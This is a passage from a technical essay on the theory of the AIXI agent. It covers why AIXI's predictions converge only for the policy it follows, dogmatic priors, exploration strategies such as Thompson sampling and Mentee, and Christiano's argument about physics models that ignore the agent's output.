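(value of π under ξ) − (value of π in μ) → 0

as the history grows. Here a value is the discounted sum of future rewards divided by the total weight of the remaining steps. It therefore stays between 0 and 1 and doesn't shrink merely because less of the future is left. Hutter's version had shown only that the gap vanishes on average.

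A policy and an environment together determine a probability for every possible history. The proof starts from dominance, which guarantees that anything that can really happen has a positive probability under the mixture. By a classical theorem, the mixture's probabilities for the entire future then merge with the true ones, meaning that the largest difference between the two probabilities of any event shrinks to zero. A value is the expectation of a quantity between 0 and 1, so the policy's values under the mixture and in the true environment can differ by no more than that largest difference.

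Both sets of probabilities in this argument assume that the agent follows π. A future in which the agent does something else has probability zero under both, so they agree about it trivially, whatever μ and the mixture predict would happen there. The proof therefore gives no information about policies that depart from π. Leike points out that another policy may have a higher value than π in the true environment. If the agent underestimates that policy's value, it may not follow the policy, and then it will not learn that its estimate was wrong.

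The limitation also applies to agents that do not mix many hypotheses. Leike proves the same convergence for an agent that selects one environment by minimum description length, and for one that weights a sequence of percepts by the single shortest program that produces it. Both agents learn the value of the policy they follow, which may not be a good policy.

### From good predictions to good actions

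Hutter gave two reasons why an agent whose predictions converge might still not act like an agent that knows μ. First, if two actions have nearly equal values, a tiny error in the estimates can change which one ranks higher, although the agent loses almost nothing by taking the slightly worse action. The second reason, which he called more serious, is that the predictions must also converge for the alternative actions, and the theorem covers only the action taken.

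He therefore defined a class of environments that avoids this difficulty. He called an environment μ uniform if the mixture's error about any alternative action is at most a constant multiple of its error about the action taken. As the error about the action taken goes to zero, so does the error about the alternatives. If the horizon is also bounded and near-ties between actions matter little, the share of AIXI's decisions that are wrong goes to zero too. But he conceded that some relevant environments are not uniform.

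The swapped example is one of them. If B is true, action 1 yields a reward of 1 with certainty, but the mixture gives that reward a probability of 1/11, so its error about action 1 is 10/11. Its error about action 0 is zero, and no multiple of that is as large as 10/11. With the permanent penalty, AIXI makes the wrong decision at every step.

Hutter nevertheless claimed that AIXI could asymptotically learn every relevant problem, meaning that its share of wrong decisions would go to zero, though he allowed that some strange environments might be exceptions. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) reports that the stronger conjecture, that AIXI comes to act optimally in every computable environment, is false in general because some universal priors prevent it. This failure is easy to construct with only three programs. In the full mixture, infinitely many programs assign bonuses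 and penalties to each untried action, and the balance between them depends on the universal machine.

Even an agent that is willing to try things learns slowly this way. Hutter gives an example in which only one of many possible actions is ever rewarded. Suppose there are 1,024 actions, so specifying the right one takes about 10 bits. A sequence predictor facing a 10-bit unknown makes roughly 10 mistakes. An agent that takes a wrong action rules out only that action, so in the worst case it fails 1,023 times, and no policy can avoid this. After 500 failures, 524 candidate environments remain, and all of them predicted every failure correctly. If K is the number of bits needed to specify the right action, the agent's errors can therefore grow like 2^K, while a predictor's errors grow like K.

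### Why more of the same data does not help

A longer record removes weight from environments that keep mispredicting the results of the chosen actions, but it doesn't change the odds among environments that are predictively equivalent to the true one. As the others lose weight, AIXI's estimate for an untried action approaches the prior-weighted average over the equivalent environments. In the swapped version, the estimate for action 1 is 5/11 after a single reward of 0.5 and still 5/11 after a million.

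AIXI can get evidence about an action without taking it, because the odds between environments stay frozen only while they agree on every percept, and percepts include observations. Suppose the agent in the swapped version watches another player take action 1 and receive 1. If C gives a reward of 0 to anyone who takes action 1, this observation eliminates C. A more complicated program survives, which gives other players 1 for action 1 but gives this agent 0. If that program is 18 bits long, and B is 13 bits long and gives everyone 1 for action 1, B is now favoured by 32 to 1. A program like A, which gives the agent a fixed reward, may also survive, but as before it doesn't affect the comparison. AIXI therefore tries action 1, even if the penalty would be permanent.

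This is how AIXI generalizes to actions it has never taken, which is a real strength of a simplicity prior. But the observation only eliminated the shorter rival. The surviving programs again agree on the whole record, so the odds of 32 to 1 are a ratio of their prior weights. Watching the other player a thousand more times would not change those odds. Only taking action 1 can distinguish the two programs, and AIXI takes it only if the prior already makes it look worthwhile.

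### Observing and intervening

Causal inference has a related distinction between seeing something happen and making it happen. A barometer falls before a storm, so a low reading is a reason to expect rain, unless someone pushed the needle down by hand. A table of past readings and weather does not settle what pushing the needle would do, because models with different causal arrows can fit the same table. Judea Pearl's do-operator denotes setting a quantity instead of observing it.

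The double bar in AIXI's formulas similarly marks the actions as set from outside the program. If the action were instead treated as an ordinary uncertain event, a Bayesian certain of taking one action could not condition on taking another, because conditional probabilities are undefined for events of probability zero, as Hoang (2020) points out in *Purely Bayesian counterfactuals versus Newcomb's paradox*. Hoang explains that in AIXI's framework, the expected reward for an action does not depend on how likely AIXI considers that action, so AIXI can evaluate action 1 even when it is certain to take action 0.

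The comparison with the barometer is inexact because AIXI sets its own actions. Its data about action 0 come from experiments, and within its framework no hidden common cause can distort them. But it has never tried action 1. Its data are more like those from a medical trial in which every patient received the drug. Enrolling more patients would give a more precise recovery rate with the drug, but the trial would still have no control group.

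## Priors that make AIXI misbehave, and what exploration repairs

Leike and Hutter looked for universal machines that make the balance between bonuses and penalties for untried actions as bad as possible. AIXI's definition allows all of these machines because it requires only universality.

The main tool is a fact about mixtures. If ξ is a universal mixture and ρ is any environment in its class, then the weighted sum qξ + q′ρ is also a universal mixture, provided q is positive and q + q′ is at most 1. This is because the sum still gives every environment a positive weight. A single environment can therefore hold 99.9% of the weight in a legitimate prior.

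### A prior that makes all policies equal

The indifference prior applies to an agent with a finite lifetime of m steps. Suppose there are two actions, 0 and 1, and let U be an ordinary universal machine. A new machine U′ treats the first m bits of its program as a key. It runs the rest of the program on U, but it flips the agent's action at every step where the key has a 1. In symbols,

U′(sp, a) = U(p, a XOR s),

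where s is the key, p is the rest of the program, a is the sequence of actions, and XOR is the operation that does the flipping. For a given p, the programs with different keys all have the same length and so the same weight. With m = 2, p receives these actions:

| Agent's actions | Key 00 | Key 01 | Key 10 | Key 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 00 | 01 | 10 | 11 |
| 01 | 01 | 00 | 11 | 10 |
| 10 | 10 | 11 | 00 | 01 |
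| 11 | 11 | 10 | 01 | 00 |

Every row contains the same four sequences in a different order. Averaged over the keys, p receives each sequence equally often whatever the agent does, so the mixture's percept probabilities don't depend on the actions, and all policies have the same value. Reacting to percepts doesn't help, because each step has its own key bit, and learning one bit gives no information about the next.

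Under each hypothesis, the reward still depends on the action. If p gives reward 1 for action 1, half of the keys make action 1 the rewarded action and the other half make it action 0, so the advantages of the two actions cancel exactly.

Leike and Hutter call this machine unnatural. It has no programs of m bits or fewer, and its key has to be as long as the agent's lifetime. If the agent lives longer than m steps, its actions after step m matter again. They also point out that prediction has a similar problem. When the shortest program for a sequence is longer than m bits, the error bound doesn't rule out a mistake at each of the first m steps. The indifference prior alone therefore doesn't show that agents are much more vulnerable than predictors.

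### The dogmatic prior

The dogmatic prior is more serious, because its effect need not end. Choose any computable policy π, such as "always take action 0", and define an environment ν as follows. While the agent follows π, ν gives percepts the same probabilities as the universal mixture ξ. After the first action that departs from π, ν pays 0 for ever, an outcome Leike and Hutter call hell. Now choose a small number ε and form the new universal mixture

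ξ′ = ½ν + (ε/2)ξ.

As long as the agent follows π, ν and ξ assign the same probability to everything it receives, so the odds between them stay frozen. The posterior weight of ν is

½ / (½ + ε/2) = 1/(1 + ε),

and ξ has the remaining ε/(1 + ε). These weights are the same after one step and after a million.

Following π has the same value under ν as under ξ, so it has that value under ξ′ too. Departing from π earns nothing under ν and at most 1 under ξ, since values lie between 0 and 1. The value of departing is therefore at most

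1/(1 + ε) × 0 + ε/(1 + ε) × 1 = ε/(1 + ε),

which is less than ε. Whenever the expected value of following π is above ε, π's next action is the only optimal one.

With ε = 0.01, ν has 99.01% of the weight and ξ has 0.99%. Departing from π is worth at most 0.0099, even if ξ gives probability one to a reward of 1 at every later step. An agent that expects an average reward of only 0.02 from π will still follow it, although another policy might earn 50 times as much. It departs only if the average reward it expects from π falls below 0.0099, and a smaller ε lowers that threshold.

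The true environment need not contain any hell. If someone forced the agent to depart from π once and it then received a positive reward, that percept would contradict ν, which would lose all its weight. Forced exploration can therefore rule out ν, but no fixed period of it can repair every bad prior. For any n, a prior can favour a variant of ν that allows any action for the first n steps and punishes only later departures from π. Forced exploration during those n steps would leave the variant's odds against ξ unchanged.

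Leike adds a third example, the Gödel prior, which prevents a computable version of AIXI called AIXItl from taking any action at all.

### Why AIXI has no invariance theorem

Changing a sequence predictor's universal machine adds at most a fixed number of mistakes, but Leike and Hutter conclude that no similar theorem can hold for AIXI. The interpreter that runs the ordinary machine's programs on the dogmatic machine adds about −log₂ ε bits, or 7 bits for ε = 0.01. Those 7 bits add at most about seven mistakes to a predictor's error bound, but the same change can make AIXI lose nearly all the available reward forever.

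The construction can also make AIXI imitate any computable policy π. Under geometric discounting with γ = 0.99, the first 459 rewards carry 99% of the total weight. There are finitely many histories of that length, so we can choose an ε smaller than π's value under ξ after each of them. AIXI then copies π for 459 steps, so its value is within 0.01 of π's in every environment, including incomputable ones. An agent with a finite lifetime can copy π for its whole life, even if π is incomputable.

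This undermines Legg and Hutter's intelligence measure. AIXI gets the highest score only if the measure uses AIXI's own mixture. An AIXI built on a dogmatic machine can score arbitrarily close to the minimum on a measure that uses another machine. The same AIXI can also score badly if the measure changes. Suppose the measure puts 99% of its weight on an environment where AIXI's first action leads to a reward of 0 forever and any other first action leads to a reward of 1 forever. AIXI then scores at most 0.01, while a policy that starts differently scores at least 0.99. With a suitable machine, even a policy of doing nothing scores arbitrarily close to the maximum.

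A dogmatic prior can make AIXI do badly even on simple tasks. Suppose an agent earns 1 for each bit it predicts correctly, and π gets only every third bit right. AIXI with a dogmatic prior for π earns an average of 1/3, whereas random guessing earns 1/2. In a bandit problem, it can stay forever on any slot machine with a positive average payout. Leike and Hutter do, however, make an exception for a Bayesian agent whose hypotheses all have a finite number of states and always let it get back to where it was. If the agent also looks further and further ahead, it comes to act optimally whatever its prior, because mistakes in such worlds cause only a temporary loss.

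### Every policy is Pareto optimal

AIXI is Pareto optimal for any universal prior, but so is every other policy. Leike and Hutter prove this by contradiction.

Let π be any policy, and suppose a rival does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. The two policies must choose different actions after some history h that both can produce. Now consider an environment that reproduces the percepts in h, then gives reward 1 forever if the next action is π's and reward 0 forever otherwise. π gets more reward than the rival in this environment, which contradicts the assumption. The environment is computable even if π isn't, because its program only needs to contain one finite history and one action.

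For example, an agent that resigns every chess game on its first move is Pareto optimal in the class of all computable environments. The class includes an environment that gives a reward of 1 forever for resigning and punishes everything else, so any policy that plays on does worse there than the resigning agent. Since even this agent is Pareto optimal, AIXI's Pareto optimality is not evidence that it is intelligent.

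### Are the bad machines just contrived?

Nobody would choose a dogmatic machine by accident, and Leike and Hutter agree that their machines should be considered unnatural. Their results don't show that AIXI would misbehave if its prior were based on an ordinary programming language. But excluding bad machines in general requires a definition of what makes a machine natural.

Müller (2010), in *Stationary Algorithmic Probability*, tried to distinguish natural universal machines from unnatural ones. He starts with an ordinary universal machine and a string s of a million random bits. A second machine prints s when its program is the single bit 0, and it runs the ordinary machine on the rest of the program when the first bit is 1. Both machines are universal, but s has a probability of about 2^(−1,000,000) on the ordinary machine and more than 1/2 on the second. Müller noticed that the second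 machine needs only one extra bit to emulate the ordinary one, while the ordinary machine needs about a million to emulate the second. Perhaps unnatural machines are in general the ones that are hard to emulate.

He therefore fed random bits to a universal machine and followed the chain of universal machines that it emulated along the way. If the chain settled into a stable pattern, the share of time it spent at each machine would give that machine a natural weight. Müller proved that it doesn't settle. He built a sequence of universal machines in which machine i reads i bits and, unless all of them are zeros, continues as machine i + 1, a slightly modified copy. The probability of moving along this sequence for ever is

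(1 − 1/2) × (1 − 1/4) × (1 − 1/8) × … ≈ 0.289.

The chain can drift away and never return, and no stable distribution over all universal machines exists. Restricted sets of machines can have one, but the choice of set is arbitrary. Müller also argues that any other method faces a similar obstacle, because relabelling all the output strings turns one acceptable set of machines into another.

Averaging over machines doesn't remove the arbitrary choice of machine either, because the weights are then arbitrary. Young proves that the weighted averages of universal mixtures are exactly the universal mixtures.

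Another option is to accept only machines that have short interpreters to and from some reference machine. Leike and Hutter object that this just moves the problem to the reference machine. Their figures also suggest that the limit on interpreter length would have to be very strict to exclude a dogmatic prior for a simple policy π, such as "always take action 0". When ε = 0.01, the dogmatic machine needs only 7 bits to run the ordinary one. The interpreter in the other direction has to describe π, ε and the ordinary machine, and these descriptions are short if π is simple.

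People might settle the choice of machine by convention, since mathematics can't settle it. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) proposes that everyone agree on one minimal machine and use interpreters to run their preferred languages on it. This is meant to keep the constants in learning bounds small, which is enough for prediction. But for AIXI, a few bits can determine whether the agent ever explores, so people would have to agree on the machine almost exactly, and the one they agreed on could still be a bad choice.

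*Realism about the external world* (2026) takes the opposite approach and counts a claim as a prediction of its theory only if it holds for every universal machine. Much of prediction theory meets this standard, but AIXI's choice of action generally does not, since there is a dogmatic machine for every computable policy. The usual defence of the prior's objectivity is that different Solomonoff priors converge as data accumulate. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) argues that this defence is unavailable to anyone who uses computable approximations. It can also fail for an agent that doesn't approximate, because the agent may never receive the data that would make two priors converge.

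The objection that the machines are contrived therefore has some merit, but they still rule out a general theorem that AIXI behaves well. A guarantee of good behavior has to assume more about the machine than universality.

### AIXI stops exploring without a rigged prior

Neither a long horizon nor a general prior is sufficient to solve AIXI's exploration problems, although Hutter expected in *Towards a Universal Theory of Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Probability* that most of them would vanish if the horizon were long enough or the prior general enough. A dogmatic prior gives positive weight to every environment in the class, so it is as general as any other, and a longer horizon doesn't help against a permanent penalty.

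Lattimore and Hutter's *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (2011) defines two standards for long-run success. An agent's shortfall at a given time is the difference between the best value it could still achieve and the value of its own policy. Strong asymptotic optimality requires the shortfall to go to zero in every environment of the class. Weak asymptotic optimality only requires the average shortfall over time to go to zero, so the agent may keep making large mistakes if they become rare enough. Hutter had conjectured that AIXI meets the weak standard in all computable environments, but Laurent Orseau disproved this in 2010. According to *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, the key idea of his proof is that AIXI eventually stops exploring.

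Suppose AIXI never takes action 1 again after some step. Then there is a computable environment that is identical up to that step, but in which action 1 later starts to give the maximum reward forever. AIXI receives the same percepts there, so it behaves the same way and misses the reward, which contradicts the conjecture.

*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) gives an example with an ordinary prior. Action 0 always yields a reward of 0.5. Action 1 yields 0 until some unknown step i, if ever, and 1 from then on. The agent assigns probability 1/2 to action 1 always yielding 0, and probability 1/(2(i + 1)(i + 2)) to each possible switching step i = 0, 1, 2, .... Its discount factor is 0.9.

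At step 0, the chance that action 1 already pays is 1/4. Trying it once and returning to action 0 if it fails is worth

0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.5875,

compared with 0.5 for never trying it, so the agent explores. Now suppose it takes action 1 at step 100 and receives 0. This rules out every starting step up to 100, and the hypothesis that action 1 never pays rises to 102/103. At any later step, another try is worth at most

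102/103 × 0.45 + 1/103 × 1 ≈ 0.455,

which is less than 0.5. The agent never tries again. If action 1 starts to pay at step 1,000, the agent goes on earning half of what it could, for ever. It needed no threat of hell to stop, only an ordinary judgement that one more test wasn't worth its cost.

### What exploring agents can guarantee

Simple random exploration doesn't solve the problem in general environments. Suppose an agent experiments with probability 1/t at step t, and an opportunity appears only at steps 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on. The expected number of experiments at those steps is 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1, so the agent may well never find it. Making the exploration probability decay more slowly helps with this opportunity but not with rarer ones.

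In Thompson sampling, the agent instead draws one environment at random, with probability equal to its posterior weight, and follows the best policy for that environment long enough to cover most of the agent's discounted future. Then it draws again. In the earlier example with a permanent penalty under C, AIXI never tries action 1. A Thompson sampler draws B about once in 11 draws, and then tries action 1 because B gives a bonus for it. Under the dogmatic prior with ε = 0.01, about one draw in 101 comes from the ordinary mixture, so the agent will not follow π forever if another policy is better.

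*Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (Leike, Lattimore and colleagues, 2016) proves that the expected shortfall of a Thompson sampling agent goes to zero in every environment of a countable class. The posterior weight of the true environment never shrinks to zero, so the agent keeps drawing that environment and testing the best policy for it. Hypotheses that predict more reward than the true environment delivers lose weight when the agent acts on them. The agent doesn't meet the strong standard, because it can keep making tests that lose reward forever, at longer and longer intervals. The paper leaves open whether it meets the weak standard.

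An optimistic agent acts on the most favourable hypothesis it still considers plausible, which would again be B in the example with B and C. A knowledge-seeking agent ignores reward and chooses the actions it expects to change its posterior weights most. BayesExp, designed by Tor Lattimore, normally acts like AIXI but explores in bursts, as a knowledge-seeking agent would, whenever the information it expects to gain exceeds a slowly falling threshold. Inq decides at random whether to explore, with a probability that depends on the information it expects to gain.

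| Method | What it guarantees | Restriction |
|---|---|---|
| Thompson sampling | Expected shortfall goes to zero | Costly tests may never end |
| Optimism | Average shortfall goes to zero | Only in a restricted set of environments |
| Knowledge-seeking | Correct predictions off-policy as well | Does not aim for reward |
| BayesExp | Average shortfall goes to zero | The horizon must grow more slowly than the agent's age |
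| Inq | Shortfall itself goes to zero | Geometric or similar discounting |

Bursts of knowledge-seeking address the gap between prediction and action by producing evidence about actions that AIXI would not take. With a suitable prior, there is only a finite amount of information to gain, so the bursts become rarer. Thompson sampling explores more narrowly because it tests only policies that are optimal in some environment it draws. Leike and colleagues note that it may therefore never learn what other actions would do.

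*Asymptotically Optimal Agents* also proves that no computable agent meets either standard in all deterministic computable environments, and that no deterministic agent meets the strong standard under any reasonable discounting. The second result does not apply to Inq, because Inq acts at random.

An agent with a long-run guarantee can still lose a lot of reward along the way. Leike and colleagues consider a set of slot machines. One is known to pay 1 − ε, and of the n others, one pays 1 and the rest pay nothing. If ε is small enough, AIXI's best choice is the known machine. With n = 100 and ε = 0.01, AIXI gives up a total reward of 1 over 100 steps, while a Thompson sampler tries about 50 machines before it finds the best one and loses about 50. Their bound on total losses also requires that the agent can recover from mistakes, so it doesn't apply in a world with permanent traps.

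### The price of trying everything

Cohen and colleagues show that an asymptotically optimal agent, one that comes to act optimally in every computable environment, can't avoid the danger of traps. Their argument adapts the one that showed that AIXI isn't asymptotically optimal. They assume that the true environment never offers rewards close to the maximum for ever (the No Heaven assumption). Suppose the agent tries some course of action only n times, although the opportunity keeps coming back. Some computable environment matches the true one until the next try and then gives the maximum reward for ever. To act optimally in that environment too, the agent has to keep trying the course of action, even if it could be a trap.

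Suppose one of those courses of action destroys the agent with probability at least 1/1,000 each time. The chance of surviving 10,000 tries is then less than 1 in 20,000. Because the agent never stops trying, it is eventually destroyed with probability one unless the opportunity disappears. Cohen and colleagues call an agent that has lost all such opportunities incapacitated. They compare it to a person who cannot be trusted with a pen, because almost any real ability to act includes the ability to harm oneself. The result is slightly milder for an agent that meets the weak standard, since the opportunities may become negligibly rare instead of disappearing.

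An agent that has walked into a trap can still be asymptotically optimal. The definition compares its policy with the best policy from its present position, and inside a trap with no way out, all policies earn the same reward. Leike and colleagues acknowledge that an asymptotically optimal agent has no reason to avoid traps and must even explore them, in case one contains something valuable.

A co-author of the 2020 paper recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it unlikely, but it bothered him that he could never find out. In a case like this, AIXI's decision to stop exploring looks reasonable. But the same formula produces both sensible caution and the dogmatic agent's refusal to leave a nearly worthless policy, and the only difference is the prior.

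Cohen and colleagues propose a compromise called Mentee, an agent that leaves exploration to a mentor, such as a human. Most of the time it maximizes expected reward like AIXI, but when it expects to learn enough, it lets the mentor choose the actions. They prove that its long-run performance at least matches the mentor's if its prior includes the mentor's actual policy and its horizon stays bounded. The probability that it asks for help goes to zero. The mentor doesn't have to be an expert. In a simple test environment where some mistakes were permanent, Mentee outperformed both a weak mentor and the existing asymptotically optimal agents.

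This guarantee is weaker than asymptotic optimality because it compares Mentee with its mentor, not with the best possible policy. It is also only as safe as the mentor's choices. If the mentor never takes some action, Mentee may have only its prior to judge that action by, and whether Mentee ever tries it then depends on the prior.

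## Physics models that ignore the agent's output

The dogmatic prior requires a deliberately chosen universal machine. In *AIXI and Existential Despair*, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano argues that an AIXI-like agent could behave just as arbitrarily with an ordinary machine. If the agent runs on a physical computer and learns physics well enough to explain what that computer does, the simplest explanation of its data may be a physical simulation that does not use the agent's actions.

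### Two wires and two models

Christiano describes an agent, A, that approximates AIXI and runs on a computer inside an indestructible box, so A cannot damage its own hardware. Wire W1 carries signals into the box, and wire W2 carries signals out. The laws and initial conditions of the universe have a short description, which A can infer. Christiano first pretends that A can do perfect Solomonoff induction, although no physical computer can.

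Two programs then predict A's percepts perfectly. Both simulate physics and read the next percept off W1. Model 1 overwrites the voltage on W2 with whatever action A supplies. Model 2 ignores the action but still predicts correctly, because its simulation includes A's computer, which computes the same outputs as the real one and sends them down the simulated W2.

Suppose W2 controls a lamp and W1 carries the picture from a camera pointed at it. When A switches the lamp on, both models predict a picture of a lit lamp. They disagree only about what the camera would have shown if A had left the lamp off. Model 1 predicts a dark lamp, while Model 2 still predicts a lit one because the simulated computer switches it on regardless of the action the program receives. In the comments under the post, Christiano writes the models as functions f1(y) and f2(y) of A's output y, where f1 uses y and f2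 ignores the y it is given and recomputes it from the environment. The functions agree on the outputs A actually produces and disagree on others.

Both models can be perfect predictors, because Model 2's physics carries the signal along an intact wire and Model 1's physics stops the signal at a cut further down. One commenter objected that they can't both be, because Model 1 is correct when W2 is intact and Model 2 is correct when someone has cut it. Model 1's physics holds everywhere except at W2, and its program needs extra code to specify that exception. Another commenter thought Model 1 should be simpler, because Model 2 seemed to leave an "A-shaped hole in the universe" where different laws apply.

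### The 10,000-bit gap

Christiano assumes that once a program contains the universe, it needs another 10,000 bits to specify the signals on the wires. He explained in the comments that these bits specify where the wires are and how to read W1 and set W2 at the right times. Both models need the instructions for W1, so they differ only in the instructions for W2. When a commenter pointed this out, Christiano agreed that W2 takes substantially fewer bits once the program has located W1, but he thought the number was still large enough for his argument. In the post, he had called 10,000 bits for A's control of W2 "quite optimistic", meaning that the real number was probably higher.

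The 10,000-bit figure is therefore an assumption, as he says. If it is right, Model 2 has 2^10,000 (a 3,011-digit number) times the weight of Model 1. This ratio stays the same however long A runs, because the two models make the same predictions.

Model 2 doesn't affect which action A chooses, because it ignores A's output and so adds the same amount to the value of every policy. A's choice therefore depends on the programs that do respond to its output. Model 1 is one of these, though its weight is tiny. Christiano thinks A is unlikely to act on it, because many much shorter programs also fit the data and respond to A's output in some way. His deliberately silly example, Model 3, works like Model 2, except that if A ever outputs the string 0011011000111010100, the next percept includes a large reward.

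The trigger string has 19 bits, and the program also needs code to detect it and change the reward. Suppose the string and this code take 100 bits in total.

| Model | What it does with A's output | Length beyond Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | Sets the voltage on W2 | 10,000 bits |
| Model 2 | Ignores it | none |
| Model 3 | Ignores it, except for one rewarded string | 100 bits |

Model 3 then has 2^9,900 times the weight of Model 1, so even large stakes under Model 1 make little difference. If outputting the string would lose a million (about 2^20) times as much reward under Model 1 as it would gain under Model 3, the weighted gain would still be about 2^9,880 times the weighted loss.

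### Testing one string after another

If no other programs interfered, A would immediately output Model 3's string. When no reward came, Model 3 would be ruled out, and the signals on W1 would continue as before. But the same argument applies to a Model 4 with a different string, and then to a Model 5. Christiano adds that A wouldn't literally work through such a list, because other programs would affect its behaviour in more complicated ways. He offers the example only to give an idea of how A would fail.

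The list is far too long for A to finish. A could fit all 524,288 strings of 19 bits into 524,306 outputs by overlapping them, but the list continues with longer strings. A trigger of n bits adds only about n bits to a program, plus a little to specify n, so a program can have a trigger of more than 9,000 bits and still be shorter than Model 1. Even at 300 bits, there are more strings than atoms in the observable universe.

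Many variants also remain possible after a failed test. For example, an early test can't eliminate a program that gives the reward only from step 1,000,000 onwards, or one that gives it only the second time A outputs the string.

### Whether bonuses and penalties cancel

A commenter replied to Christiano that the trigger models should cancel. For every program that adds some reward when A outputs a certain string, another subtracts the same amount. The two seem equally complex, and neither loses weight while A avoids the string. If all trigger models come in such pairs, they have no more influence on A than Model 2 does. Christiano's post had already compared this idea to discussions of Pascal's wager, in which a god who rewards belief might be offset by one who punishes it. He accepted that everything could cancel, but considered it "outlandishly unlikely".

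The commenter's pairing is plausible as a rough picture, because a program can often turn a bonus into a penalty by changing a single sign. But the two have to cancel almost exactly before Model 1 can determine the action. In the example, Model 1 has 2^(−9,900) of Model 3's weight, so the bonus and the penalty have to match to almost 3,000 decimal places. The paired programs may not be equally long, and a difference of one bit leaves half of the larger effect uncancelled.

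Equal program lengths would not make the bonuses and penalties cancel either, because AIXI's rewards are bounded. Suppose they lie between 0 and 1 and A currently receives 0.2 per step. A bonus can add up to 0.8, while a penalty can subtract at most 0.2, so with equal weights the string is worth trying. If A currently receives 0.9, the possible gain is 0.1 and the possible loss is 0.9, so A does better to avoid the string. Since A has to output something, it must also compare strings. A row of nineteen zeros has a shorter description than most 19-bit strings, so programs that use it as a trigger have more weight. A would therefore favor such simple strings when its rewards are low and avoid them when its rewards are high.

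At a reward of exactly 0.5, the gain and the loss are equal, but A may still benefit from finding out which program is true. If the reward changes only on the step after the string, trying the string raises A's expected total reward whenever more than one step remains, as in the earlier calculation for programs B and C. A bonus and a penalty of equal length and size therefore cancel only if A cannot use what it learns, for instance because both last forever.

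Christiano doesn't work out which way the imbalance goes in the full mixture, and he has no proof that it leads to bad behaviour. He argues that Model 1's share is so small that even a tiny imbalance between the bonuses and penalties for a string will almost certainly outweigh whatever Model 1 implies about that string.

### The models that respond to actions

Deleting Model 2 would change none of A's choices, despite its enormous weight. A commenter suggested excluding every program that ignores its input, since this would hardly change the decision rule. Christiano answered that programs only slightly more complicated than Model 2 do depend on the input, and that A cannot use its data to distinguish them from Model 2. Both points are correct. The exclusion would leave Model 3 and its relatives in place, and they are short because they share Model 2's simple physics. A's choices depend on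 the weight of these programs relative to those that connect A's actions to the world sensibly.

Model 1 isn't always the shortest of the sensible programs. Another commenter imagined connecting A to a repeater that sends back its output. A program that copies its input is then much simpler than one that ignores A's output and produces the same sequence for complicated reasons. Christiano replied that a simulation of the universe contains A and therefore produces A's outputs without assuming anything beyond physics. This explains why the simulation predicts well, but not why it would be shorter than a program of a few bits. His argument needs percepts rich enough that a simulated universe is the shortest explanation for them.

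A realistic agent would not have a complete theory of the universe. Christiano acknowledges that it would use a local model, with more information about its surroundings and less exact predictions, but says that similar problems arise for identical reasons. However, a local model changes the relative lengths of the programs. A simulation that starts with the initial conditions of the universe eventually produces A's computer, so the program needs no extra bits to describe it. A model of one room has to include the computer in its starting state. A local version of Model 2 therefore has to describe A's hardware and software, while a local version of Model 1 can leave out the inside of the box and use the actions instead. If that description takes more than 10,000 bits and locating W2 takes 10,000 bits, the local version of Model 1 is the shorter program.

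This advantage disappears if A has read its own source code. The percepts then contain the code, so every program that predicts them correctly has to reproduce it, and Model 2 can reuse it to predict A's outputs.

### Whether the agent can simulate itself

Several commenters objected that AIXI can't contain a model of itself. Wyeth and Hutter explain that this is because AIXI is harder to compute than the environments in its hypothesis class. No computer can run exact AIXI, so no program in that class can simulate a computer running it. If A were exact AIXI, its hypotheses would therefore not include an accurate Model 2.

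Christiano's A is an approximation that runs on an ordinary computer, so an ordinary program can simulate it. His pretence combines the weights from exact AIXI with the actions of a computable machine. If exact AIXI chose the actions instead, Model 2 would still simulate the computable machine. It would mispredict as soon as AIXI and that machine chose different actions and the difference showed up in the percepts.

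Incomputability gives exact AIXI less protection than this suggests. A program that ignores the actions only has to match those that AIXI actually takes, which may be simple even though AIXI's whole policy is incomputable. In an earlier example, AIXI took action 0 at every step, and a program can predict the consequences by simulating a machine that always outputs 0.

An approximate agent has a different difficulty, because to predict its next percept with Model 2, A would have to simulate itself, and the simulated A would have to simulate another A, without end. Christiano answered that he can't simulate himself either, but can still learn that human behaviour results from physical law. His point is that an agent can give weight to a hypothesis without running it from start to finish.

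He had already considered in his post how the same limitation might save A. A knows its own actions, so it can easily check Model 1 against the signals on W2, but it has time to check only a few of Model 2's predictions for those signals. It therefore has to multiply Model 2's probability by the chance that the simulation's unchecked predictions are also correct. If A treats each unchecked prediction as a coin toss, each one halves Model 2's probability, a loss of one bit. After about 10,000 of them, A would consider Model 1 as likely as Model 2.

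Christiano doubts that this would work, and he considers relying on an AI's failure to realize something very fragile. A good inference method should give some fixed probability to the hypothesis that physics produces all of A's outputs. If that probability is 1/1,000, Model 2 loses about 10 bits in total, however many outputs A never checks. A might also know that an algorithm produces its outputs, and so have a direct reason to consider the two models equivalent on the actual history.

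A may also be able to observe its own hardware. Suppose it sees an event in its processor that determines the next signal on W2. Model 1 uses physics to predict what happens inside the computer, so it has to predict that event in the same way as Model 2. Once the event has occurred, Model 2 can predict the signal as well as Model 1 can. Model 1 has an advantage only when A sees the signal but not the events that caused it, which Christiano thinks may be rare.

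### What free inputs pay for

In a 2025 comment under *AIXI and Existential Despair*, Cole Wyeth replied that Christiano had misread AIXI's complexity penalty. Wyeth calls the actions basically "free", since AIXI's programs receive them as input. He concludes that Christiano's argument mainly applies when something can corrupt AIXI's actions, or to a different agent that uses a joint mixture. He makes the same distinction in *Unbounded Embedded Agency* (2025), where he writes that AIXI "only does Solomonoff induction on the percepts".

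He is right that AIXI's definition doesn't require programs to predict the actions. If it did, Model 1 would need extra code to explain A's choices, while Model 2 would get that explanation from its simulation. But the 10,000 bits are for the instruction to set the voltage on W2 at certain times, which is part of the program and counts towards its length. In the repeater world, the corresponding instruction is just "copy", while in a simulated universe it has to pick out one wire from everything that exists.

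Receiving AIXI's actions as input can shorten the code a program needs to find the wire. The commenter asked how much code W2 adds once the program has located W1, and suggested identifying the wire through a description of AIXI's behaviour. Christiano replied that the program probably doesn't need this description, because it already receives AIXI's output. A program could begin by running physics without interference and comparing signals in the simulation with the actions it has received. If A's outputs are varied enough, a few hundred will rule out nearly every place that doesn't carry them. The program could then overwrite the signal at a place that matches.

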